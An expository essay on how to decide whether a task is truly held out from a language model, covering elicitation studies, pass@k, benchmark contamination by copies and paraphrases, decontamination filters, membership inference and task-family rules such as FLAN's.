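# Defining held-out tasks for language models whose training data may already contain them

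## Held-out tests, web-scale training and elicitation studies

A held-out task is one that a learner has not met in training, such as an exam question that the class has not practised. The usual rule in machine learning is to split the available examples into a training set and a test set, fit the model only to the training set, and report its score on the test set. This rule is easy to follow when one person owns all the data, but much harder for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from text that covers much of the public web, and the people who test them usually cannot inspect that text.

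Models are tested on held-out examples because a model with enough adjustable parameters can memorise its training data. A lookup table, for example, is always right on its own entries but useless for anything else. Memorised answers don't help on examples that played no part in training, so to answer those correctly a model has to use something it learned that also applies to new examples.

If the test examples are independent draws from some source, and none of them influenced training, then the share the model answers correctly is an unbiased estimate of the share it would get right on further draws from that source. With 1,000 test examples and 80% correct, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The estimate doesn't apply to examples from other sources, and it is unreliable if test examples have slipped into the training data.

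The textbook setting also assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, note that most machine-learning theory and practice rests on this assumption, and that it rarely holds outside controlled research. They found it hard even to define out-of-distribution data for models with enormous training sets. They therefore trained a small model from scratch on simple, correctly spelled stories, so that spelling mistakes would be new to it. Nobody can control training data this way for a commercial model that has already been trained.

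### What goes into a language model

Developers train current models in stages. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its makers published the data for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the stages in *Olmo 3*. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Mid-training continues on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. A further stage on long documents extends the length of input the model can handle and completes the base model.

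Post-training then shapes how the base model behaves. Supervised fine-tuning uses example requests paired with good responses, and preference tuning uses pairs of better and worse responses. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a process in which the model samples answers to a problem, a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

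Mid-training deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because it may give a "base model" a good deal of practice at the kind of task that an experimenter later takes to be new to it. The Olmo developers included instructions and written-out reasoning in mid-training to prepare the model for post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes mid-training on agent traces, which are logs of a model's actions with software tools and the tools' responses. In that work, the developers trained only on the model's own turns, as in supervised fine-tuning.

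Outsiders can seldom check whether a model's training data contained a given task. Many developers release a model's weights (its trained parameters) but keep the data private, and others release neither. Fully open projects such as Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026) are exceptions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was about 40, training data was among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its own test sets.

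European law now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The level of detail is limited to protect trade secrets. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively for such summaries and had found five by 12 January 2026. The number may well have grown since, because enforcement began only in August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Even a perfect summary of this kind would not help much here, because nobody can search a list of domains for a particular puzzle.

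These tests are at risk of contamination, which is the presence of test material, in any form, in a model's training data. A reworded copy counts if learning it would be enough to solve the original. Researchers were already designing tests to avoid contamination in 2021. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on 54 million public repositories from the code-sharing site GitHub. They wrote 164 new programming problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to problems from many sources. For example, more than ten repositories had solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces. The researchers also acknowledged that a problem written by hand may not be novel.

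### Elicitation studies

In an elicitation study, experimenters try to find out what a model can do by giving it assistance, such as a better prompt, worked examples, hints, fine-tuning on a small set of problems, or reinforcement learning.

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, everyone on an island either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is which from what they say. Suppose a model fails nearly all of 300 such puzzles. An experimenter fine-tunes it on 200 of them, with solutions, and it then solves 80 of the remaining 100. The fine-tuning may have revealed an ability the model already had, or it may have created a new one.

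The scores alone can't settle this. Books and websites have printed such puzzles for decades, so perhaps pretraining included thousands of them with full solutions, and the 200 examples did little more than prompt the model to use a method it already knew. Or the developers may have filtered out every such puzzle, in which case the model must have learned the method from the 200 examples or put it together from simpler skills, such as checking cases one by one. The experimenter sees 80 out of 100 in both cases, but the test puzzles have more in common with the earlier training in the first.

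Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, deliberately created this dependence. They generated arithmetic word puzzles whose logical structure could be placed in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, and trained small models only on these puzzles. Pretraining included puzzles of 2 to 20 steps in one setting but only the simplest two-step puzzles in a second, and the researchers varied how many of those they included. Every model then received the same reinforcement learning, half of it on puzzles from the second setting. When the two-step puzzles from the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the reinforcement learning failed to carry over to that setting. When they made up 1%, it carried over even to the 20-step puzzles.

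These were models of 100 million parameters in an artificial world, so one should not generalize far from the 1% figure. The design matters more, because the assistance was identical throughout and the outcome depended on a difference in earlier training that an outsider would never have noticed.

Researchers have several names for the contrast between revealing and building. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) has "teaching" versus "elicitation". Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define the two sides through what they call accessible support: the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Post-training that makes behaviours inside this set more reliable is elicitation. Post-training that enlarges the set is creation.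 The budget has to be in the definition, because a language model gives almost every string of text some probability above zero, and without a limit on attempts one could say that it was "able" to write anything at all. (The name "elicitation study" rather prejudges the matter. It should be read as the name of a procedure, whichever way the result falls.)

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, goes further and argues that the question cannot be answered without reference to the state of the base model. Qu describes an experiment in which models first learned two functions, f and g, separately, while the researchers withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine them. Neither "already known" nor "learned from scratch" describes this result well, because the models had the parts beforehand but not the combination. Having the parts does not guarantee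 success either. In Qu's own experiments, models that could reliably carry out every step sometimes failed to improve because they never sampled a complete solution that training could reward.

### Two ways of being held out

The phrase "held out" covers two different exclusions, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A task is held out from the assistance if it is absent from the prompts, examples and training data that the experimenter supplied. The experimenter controls this material and can verify that the task is absent by searching their own files. A task is held out from pretraining if it is absent from everything the model was trained on before the experiment began. Despite the name, this includes mid-training, and all of post-training if the experiment starts from a finished chat model. The experimenter usually does not control what that earlier training included and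 often cannot check it.

| | Held out from pretraining | Present in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| **Held out from the assistance** | A puzzle of 15 to 20 steps, given to a model that Zhang and colleagues had pretrained on 2 to 10 steps and then trained by reinforcement learning on 11 to 14 | A Codeforces problem with a solution in the model's GitHub data, which the experimenter left out of the fine-tuning set |
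| **Supplied in the assistance** | A puzzle that the experimenter invented this morning and pasted into the prompt with its solution | A Codeforces problem with a solution in the model's GitHub data, which the experimenter also put into the fine-tuning set |

When a paper reports results on "held-out problems" without saying more, it is safest to assume only that the problems were held out from the assistance. That is enough to show that the model did not just memorise the experimenter's examples, but it doesn't show whether the model's earlier training data contained the same problems or similar ones.

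### Counting success over many attempts

A model that fails a puzzle once may still solve it on the fortieth try, which gives an elicitation study a very different starting point from a model that never solves it. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen and colleagues found that Codex solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred.

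If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The trouble is that nobody knows p. Putting the observed success rate in its place gives a biased answer, so Chen and colleagues draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The reasoning is short. There are C(n, k) ways to pick k of the n samples, and C(n − c, k) of those picks contain only wrong answers. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random pick of k samples fails completely, and one minus it is the chance that the pick includes a success. For a benchmark, one averages the result over all the problems.

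Suppose a model produces n = 128 samples, c = 1 of them is correct, and k = 64. The fraction C(127, 64) / C(128, 64) simplifies to 64/128, so pass@64 is 0.5, as expected, because a random half of the samples will include the correct one half the time. (Putting 1/128 into the simpler formula would have given about 0.39.) For the same problem, pass@1 is 1/128, under 1%. Whether the model "can" solve the problem therefore depends a good deal on which of the two measures is used.

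Yue and colleagues used the measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at k = 128. They concluded that the training had mostly raised the probability of solutions the base models could already produce.

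The estimate for a single problem changes in large steps. With n = 128 and k = 64, it goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75 as the number of correct samples goes from zero to one to two. An estimate of zero can also be far from the true value. A model that solves a problem on 2.3% of attempts has about a one in twenty chance of failing all 128, yet its true pass@64 is roughly 0.78. Qu makes the general point that no finite number of samples can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. Results also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness in the choice of words. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a low temperature and the best pass@100 at a high one.

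Guessing, by contrast, can inflate scores. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing reaches a pass@16 of 99%. Guessing rarely produces a program that passes a set of unit tests, but it can produce the short numerical answer to a mathematics problem, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. They found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model had solved at least once.

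## Copies and paraphrases of test items in the training data

A correct solution that appears once in 128 samples may still have been in the model's training data. Ruling this out requires searching the training data for the test problem, and the result depends heavily on what counts as a match.

### Grades of overlap

One problem in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, concerns a woman named Janet whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the solver has to work out what she makes in a day. (Nine eggs remain, so $18.) A training text can overlap with this problem in several ways, roughly from the closest to the loosest:

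| Grade of overlap | A training text of this grade | What is left for the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | The problem word for word, apart from formatting | Recall the answer, if the text gives it |
| Partial copy | The first two sentences, in the middle of a worksheet | Recall some of it and work out the rest |
| Translation | The problem in Chinese | Match it across languages |
| Paraphrase | The same ducks and numbers in other words | Recognise the problem |
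| Semantic duplicate in a new setting | A baker makes 16 loaves, keeps three, gives away four and sells the rest for $2 each | Recognise the same calculation |
| Leaked answer | A problem about Janet's weekly income, whose solution gives the daily $18 on the way | Pick out the right step |
| Leaked method | A problem about 20 eggs at $3 each | Redo the calculation with other numbers |

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines a semantic duplicate as a training text that shares the logical core of a test item despite different wording or setting, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Translations and paraphrases are easy cases of semantic duplicates. Researchers disagree about whether a leaked solution method also qualifies.

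NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes several forms of benchmark contamination that the company found in its own post-training data. Problems from the MATH-500 benchmark appeared in Chinese, and some had been changed to ask for the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer. A travel puzzle appeared in other languages with 500 metres changed to 50. Some problems contained the answer to a benchmark question as an intermediate step.

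Exact duplicates get through as well. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, verbatim in the reinforcement-learning data of Olmo 3, whose developers had reported a ZebraLogic score. (The developers have since fixed the error.)

Whether a copied test item counts as contamination can depend on whether the copy includes the answer. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) defines contamination as leakage that gives a signal for the correct answer to at least one test item. By that definition, a verbatim copy of a question without its answer generally doesn't count, although any filter based on matching words would remove it.

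### Matching words

The most common filters look for n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that a test item shares with a training document. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) report in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that the developers of GPT-3 treated a shared run of 13 words as contamination, and those of GPT-4 a shared run of 50 characters. A 13-word filter typically lowercases both texts, removes their punctuation, and flags the training document if it shares any run of 13 words with the test item.

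Janet's problem has 52 words, so it contains 40 runs of 13 consecutive words. Yang and colleagues give a reworded version in which the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day" and "bakes muffins for her friends every day with four" becomes "uses four to bake muffins for her friends daily". A model that has learned the answer to one version has learned the answer to the other. But the longest runs the two versions share are "muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market", each four words long. None of the 40 runs survives, so a filter that looks for 13-word matches would miss the copy, as would one set to eight words or even five.

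Low match rates are hard to interpret because a search for shared runs of words finds near-exact copies but can miss paraphrases. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for shared eight-word runs. In the worst-affected group of training data, 0.026% of documents had matches. Most of the matches the developers removed were near-exact copies.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that GPT-3's 13-word rule flagged 0.13% of a web corpus of 630 million rows. The researchers removed those rows, retrained their models, and concluded that contamination did not explain their results. This conclusion is too broad, because removing the rows ruled out only copies that share 13 words with a test item.

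*MultiSynt/MT* (2026) reports a more direct test, which compared training on one set of documents with the benchmark matches left in and another with the matches removed. The two learning curves stayed close throughout. The contamination in that corpus may have been harmless, but the filter would have left most paraphrases in both sets, so the curves would have been close whether or not paraphrases improve benchmark performance.

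Word matching also produces false alarms. Yang and colleagues show two different group theory questions that a filter can wrongly match because both offer the same four combinations of "true" and "false" as answers.

### Matching meanings

To catch rewordings, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

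cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The simplest filter flags every pair of a test item and a training text whose similarity exceeds a threshold.

Choosing the similarity threshold is the hard part. Yang and colleagues found that an embedding search was poor at distinguishing a reworded question about American history from other questions on the same subject. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, tested five thresholds on 1.67 million mathematics problems from public reinforcement-learning datasets. Two reviewers labelled pairs without seeing the similarity scores. At a threshold of 0.80, 52 of 59 sampled removals were mistakes, because the training item was a different problem from the test item. A threshold of 0.95 produced fewer mistakes but missed over a third of the real matches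 in datasets kept aside for checking. None of the five thresholds met the precision standard Xin had set in advance.

Yang and colleagues avoided the similarity threshold by using a language model to check for matches. For each test item, their method retrieves the k most similar training texts, however low their similarity. It then prompts a strong model, GPT-4 in their case, to decide whether each text is a reworded version of the item. The embedding search therefore only has to include the true match among the k texts.

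This method revealed overlaps between samples of two widely used pretraining datasets and 8% to 18% of HumanEval, the problem set OpenAI wrote to test Codex. It also revealed reworded HumanEval problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of training examples generated by GPT-3.5. Developers who train on another model's output can evidently acquire test items even if no one copied them on purpose.

Xin's comparison also favours using a language model as a judge. Among the pairs the search returned, exact matching found only 7% of the confirmed cases in the held-out datasets, and adding word-run matching raised this to 30%. A rule that relied mainly on a language model's verdicts found 98%, and about 98% of what it flagged was correct. These percentages exclude any matches the search missed.

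Yang and colleagues then measured how much training on a reworded test set raises scores. Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 28.7% on GSM8K, and 95.3% after fine-tuning on reworded versions of the test problems. On HumanEval, a related code model went from 36.0% to 81.1% after training on reworded Python, and to 48.2% after training on translations into C. These are close to worst cases, since the fine-tuning data consisted of little but rewritten test items. The scores also cover only the items that the researchers reworded, so they don't show whether training on duplicates of some items helps with others.

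### The search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues studied Olmo 3 because its training data is public. They embedded a random 1% of the pretraining and mid-training data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text, and searched it for duplicates of four benchmarks: ZebraLogic, MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (contest programming problems) and the murder mysteries in MuSR. Each mystery is a long story with two suspects, which a program builds from a tree of logical facts. For each MBPP and CodeForces item, a language model judged 100 close matches from each of five training datasets. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs that the first had flagged.

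At least one semantic duplicate was found for every MBPP item and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. No duplicates were found for MuSR, nor anything that resembled its mysteries.

The researchers call the percentages lower bounds, because the search covered only part of the data and the judge missed up to 30% of some kinds of duplicate. However, false alarms can greatly inflate a count of items with "at least one" duplicate. In their validation, the judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. At that rate, if the errors were independent, comparing an item with 100 unrelated texts would produce at least one false alarm 99% of the time (1 − 0.955^100), before the second check. This hardly matters for MBPP, because about 40% of a random sample of its close matches were real duplicates, and exercises such as computing the volume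 of a sphere are probably common on the web.

The CodeForces figure is less certain. The judge evaluated up to 234,000 pairs, and 1,150 were confirmed as duplicates, so a false-positive rate of a few tenths of a percent after both checks could account for a good share of them. But a quarter of the 1,150 were near-verbatim restatements or plain paraphrases, which are hard to misidentify.

The researchers also ran published filters on the confirmed pairs. GPT-4's 50-character rule removed the most CodeForces duplicates, at 6.5%, and the 13-word rule removed 6.1%. No single filter removed as much as 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. The Olmo developers had already filtered this data, which probably removed the easy copies, so the same filters would remove a larger share of duplicates from raw text. But a model learns from the filtered data, so these percentages are the relevant ones for testing the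 finished model.

### What training on duplicates does

Duplicates may be present without raising scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues measured their effect. They split three of the benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with solutions written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. For each benchmark, they then tested the model on both halves and on a control, a different benchmark from a neighbouring field. They call a gain shallow generalization if it extends to the unseen half but not to the control. The table gives accuracy in percent.

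| Fine-tuning data | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR, new stories with the innocent suspect's facts changed | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases with clues reordered and categories replaced | 36.9 | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.1, 50.4 |
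| MBPP, exact duplicates | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
| MBPP, reworded tasks and new Python solutions | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

Only MuSR shows a large gain on both halves with a flat control, and its control is weak. The control is TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, on which the model scored 28%; guessing gives about 24%. When a model scores this close to chance, it might get better at mysteries without its TrueDetective score changing.

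Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates barely changed accuracy on ZebraLogic, except that the most heavily altered ones lowered it by almost nine points. The researchers suspect that these altered puzzles and their solutions differed too much from the originals. The control consists of school science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. About half of the ZebraLogic puzzles were already in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, so many items in the "unseen" half were held out from the fine-tuning but not from the earlier training.

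MBPP is an exception to this pattern. Training on semantic duplicates of its items raised scores on HumanEval, the related benchmark used as a control, by 11.7 points, a little over two standard errors of the difference. The gain therefore wasn't limited to MBPP.

Even the improvement on the unseen half of MuSR looks like the effect of ordinary practice, or what some researchers call training on the test task. By design, the fine-tuning data contained no duplicates of the mysteries in that half, but it did contain other mysteries of the same kind with good solutions. When a weaker model wrote the solutions, accuracy rose to only about 82%, which fits this explanation.

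To check whether similar texts that are not duplicates would help as much, the researchers fine-tuned on the corpus texts closest to MuSR. The score hardly changed, and they concluded that similarity of topic is not enough. But the corpus contained nothing like MuSR, so even the closest texts were not very similar to it. New mysteries built on new logical trees would have been a better comparison. If training on those raised the score on the unseen half just as much, the gain would have nothing to do with duplication itself.

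In real training data, duplicates are scattered among much other material. Spiesberger and colleagues used MBPP to estimate how often they occur naturally. Of the 0.1% of texts closest to an MBPP item, 40% were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 texts overall. To apply this rate to MuSR, they took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 with semantic duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 mysteries. They then trained three base models on the set for ten passes. On the unseen half of the mysteries, Olmo 3 scored 62.4%, compared with 51.0% after training on the clean set. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 68.9% compared with 59.0%, and 74.7% compared with 63.3%.

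The experiment is less realistic than the rate suggests. Each mystery makes up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, but the 125 mysteries together make up 5%. The rate comes from elementary Python exercises, whereas the contest problems had only a few duplicates each and MuSR had none. The Olmo result is also fragile. After five passes the two versions scored about the same on the unseen half, and the later gap arose partly because the model trained on clean data got worse.

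The Qwen results are more reliable. Nobody outside Alibaba can inspect those models' pretraining data, but each clean run and its contaminated counterpart started from the same model, so earlier exposure would have affected both. An elicitation study can use this design to measure what the added examples contribute, but not to find out whether the base model's pretraining data already contained duplicates.

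### What the definition does to the figures

NVIDIA's figures for Nemotron 3.5 look reassuring next to these. The company checked its post-training data against 30 benchmarks, using word matching and embedding search to shortlist pairs of training samples and benchmark items. Claude Opus 4.6 then labelled each pair as a direct copy, paraphrase, answer leakage, method leakage or something harmless, and rated its severity from 0 to 4. NVIDIA removed all 20,671 samples (0.09% of the data) with a contaminating label and a severity of 3 or more.

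The removed texts, however, matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions and a quarter of MATH-500. A few hundred texts among millions can compromise a whole benchmark, so the share of training data removed is almost no guide to the share of the test affected. The 76% and 100% for Olmo 3 are shares of test items, so the comparable figure for Nemotron is 6.0%.

Several things could explain the remaining gap. NVIDIA's 30 benchmarks included neither MBPP nor CodeForces, and its check did not cover pretraining data. Its pipeline is also weakest at detecting the loosest kinds of overlap. When NVIDIA tested it on altered versions it had generated of questions from Terminal-Bench and GPQA Diamond, the pipeline recovered 97% and 93% of the paraphrases, respectively, but only 74% and 65% of the versions that restated the problem in more general terms. In the Olmo study, the largest class of duplicates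 had different problem statements but the same algorithm, and made up 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP sample.

Studies also differ on what counts as contamination. Suppose a training text contains Janet's problem with 20 eggs instead of 16. Xin's reviewers labeled such items as the same template with changed numbers, and counted removing them as a mistake. NVIDIA would label this case method leakage and remove the text if the judge found it severe enough. Spiesberger and colleagues would call it a semantic duplicate, since anyone who can solve one version can solve the other.

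A decontamination rate can't be compared with others unless its rule is published, because the choice of rule can greatly change the result. Xin reports that eight rules applied to the same 1.67 million items removed between 82 and 16,067 of them, almost a 200-fold difference. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) is unusually explicit about its rule, which was to remove likely copies of individual test prompts from the training set but deliberately keep prompts that shared only a task type or template. This removed 27 of the 12,999 prompts.

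### When every lesson is a duplicate

A broad definition of a duplicate, such as any text from which one could learn to solve the test item, is open to the objection that it counts every relevant lesson as a duplicate. A model trained without duplicates would then have learned nothing useful.

In one example from the Olmo study, an MBPP item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training text uses a well-known algorithm to find the largest sum of any contiguous stretch in a list of numbers. The same algorithm solves the MBPP item once the solver replaces each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1. The study counts the pair as a semantic duplicate, but noticing that replacement is the kind of thing people mean by applying knowledge to a new problem.

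The instructions to the judges were even looser than the definition. For CodeForces, the first judge had to decide whether exposure to the training problem "could help solve the test problem", and a shared key insight was enough. The second had to decide whether the text offered significant insight into a major part of the solution. Neither standard required the text to be sufficient for solving the problem, so for some of the 76% of contest problems the model probably still had to produce a substantial part of the solution itself.

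*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* defines contamination much more narrowly, excluding any ability learned from other examples of a task, which it calls "prior task understanding". But the paper's experiments cast doubt on whether this distinction separates inflated scores from accurate ones. When the researchers continued the pretraining of GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, other examples from the same datasets often raised its scores about as much as the test items did.

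How broadly to define a duplicate depends on what the definition is for. A developer who uses a broad definition to decide what to delete loses more training data, so Xin's complaint about false removals is fair in that case. An experimenter running an elicitation study deletes nothing and only wants to know what the model had been taught beforehand. The broad definition therefore suits elicitation studies better, provided that the experimenter reports the grade of overlap, because "duplicate" alone could mean that the model had seen the answer or only the relevant chapter of the textbook.

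### Models with closed data

For most commercial models, outsiders cannot run any of these searches and can only test the model. A membership-inference test uses a model's outputs or probabilities to estimate whether a particular text was in its training data. One such test, Min-K% Prob, averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in the text that the model rates least likely. A text that was not in the training data usually contains a few tokens that the model rates as very unlikely. A text from the training data is less likely to contain such tokens, so its average tends to be higher.

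Min-K% Prob tests exact strings, and *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* notes that it is not robust to changes of wording. If a model had trained on the reworded version of Janet's problem, testing the original wording could easily give a negative result even though the model had learned the answer.

Prompt completion has the same weakness. In this test, which researchers have run on Qwen2.5, the experimenter supplies the beginning of a test item and checks whether the model reproduces the rest. Yang and colleagues point out that a model may complete a text it never trained on, and that a model trained on altered versions will not complete the original. A positive result is therefore some evidence of a verbatim copy, but a negative result does not rule out paraphrases, translations or leaked methods.

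One can try to extrapolate from Olmo 3 instead. Spiesberger and colleagues expect more duplicates in the largest commercial models, because those have more training data and because developers now deliberately generate rewordings of existing text. Better filtering could reduce the number of duplicates. But in the researchers' survey of nine model releases from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, every method that a developer named was a form of string matching. Only Google mentioned a semantic check, and it gave no details. NVIDIA's later pipeline shows that a developer can do better. Spiesberger and colleagues also warn against treating Olmo 3 as unusually contaminated, since they could find its duplicates only because its developers published the data.

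Showing that something is absent is harder still. The search for MuSR found no matches, but it covered only 1% of the pretraining data. If the full data held ten duplicates of one particular mystery, a random 1% of documents would miss all ten about 90% of the time (0.99^10). If it held a thousand mysteries in the style of MuSR, the sample would almost certainly include some. The search is therefore evidence that such mysteries were rare in pretraining, but not that any given one was absent. With a closed model, an outsider can't show even that they were rare, and for the easier items of a well-known public benchmark it is safest to assume that the training data contained a paraphrase.

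## Unseen items from a practised family of tasks

A test item may be of a kind that the model has practised thousands of times, even if an exhaustive search of the training data finds no copy or paraphrase of it. For example, there are about 8 × 10^19 ways to pair two ten-digit numbers, more than ten million times the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining. Almost every ten-digit sum is therefore new to every model, but addition is not a new task for those models.

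Calling a task unseen is therefore a claim about a task family, a set of problems that share a solution method or a form. The claim is only as reliable as the rule for deciding which problems belong to the family.

### The FLAN rule

An influential early rule came from Google researchers Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on existing datasets that they had rephrased as instructions, which they called instruction tuning. They wanted to know whether the resulting model, FLAN, could follow instructions for tasks left out of the tuning.

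Some earlier work counted a task as unseen if its dataset did not appear in training. This is a weak condition, since a model could be trained on one collection of film reviews and tested on another. Wei and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation or entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They counted a dataset as unseen only if the tuning had included no dataset from any cluster it belonged to. They therefore tuned a separate model for each cluster they tested, using the other clusters. The tuned models, called FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had worked examples in the prompt.

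Holding out a single cluster was not always enough. If two sentences mean the same thing, each follows from the other, so practice at spotting paraphrases is also practice at entailment. The researchers therefore excluded the paraphrase cluster from training when they tested entailment, and excluded the entailment cluster when they tested paraphrase. They acknowledged that assigning tasks to clusters is partly subjective.

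*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) also sorted 62 datasets into twelve tasks, but by format rather than by the skill required. It held out entailment and three other tasks, including sentence completion, which the researchers thought might be too similar to entailment. It still trained on paraphrase detection, which FLAN had excluded when testing entailment. FLAN's training for that test included commonsense datasets in which the model picks the ending of a story. Both papers called entailment unseen, although each had trained on a closely related task that the other excluded.

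The FLAN rule also applies only to instruction tuning, so it doesn't keep a held-out family out of pretraining. Wei and colleagues searched the pretraining data for test examples and found no evidence that overlap had affected the results much, but they did not search for other examples of the same task families. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* points to the many websites that list trivia questions with their answers, which provide training data for answering questions from memory.

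FLAN, an instruction-tuned model, beat its untuned counterpart on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks, most of which were presented as unfinished text. The researchers' explanation was that instructions add little when a task has the same form as pretraining. If they were right, the model had been trained on the form of these "unseen" tasks from the start of pretraining.

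### Training on the test task

Developers now deliberately include this kind of practice in pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call it training on the test task, which they define as any use of knowledge about the tests when deciding how to train. Some developers add instruction data to the pretraining mixture or rewrite part of the mixture as questions and answers. Others try several mixtures and keep the one with the best benchmark scores. None of this requires any test items, and the three researchers consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

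Filters for duplicates won't catch it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and uses the ranking to select pretraining data. Even the top-ranked documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the closest benchmark example. Xin's duplicate search made mostly mistakes at a threshold of 0.80, so no sensible threshold would remove such documents. (Similarities from different embedding models are only roughly comparable.)

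To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that test world knowledge. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored higher than older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models gained much more from this practice, and the gap shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero.

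These gaps come from a regression,

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

where A is a model's accuracy and r is the accuracy of random guessing. C is the pretraining compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Below the threshold c_e, extra compute has no effect, and above it accuracy rises with slope α. N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, and ε is noise. The coefficient θ is then the average lead of a newer model over an older one with the same compute. The equation gives newer models the same lead at every scale, even where models can only guess, which is a simplification, but it fits the data closely (R² is above 0.9).

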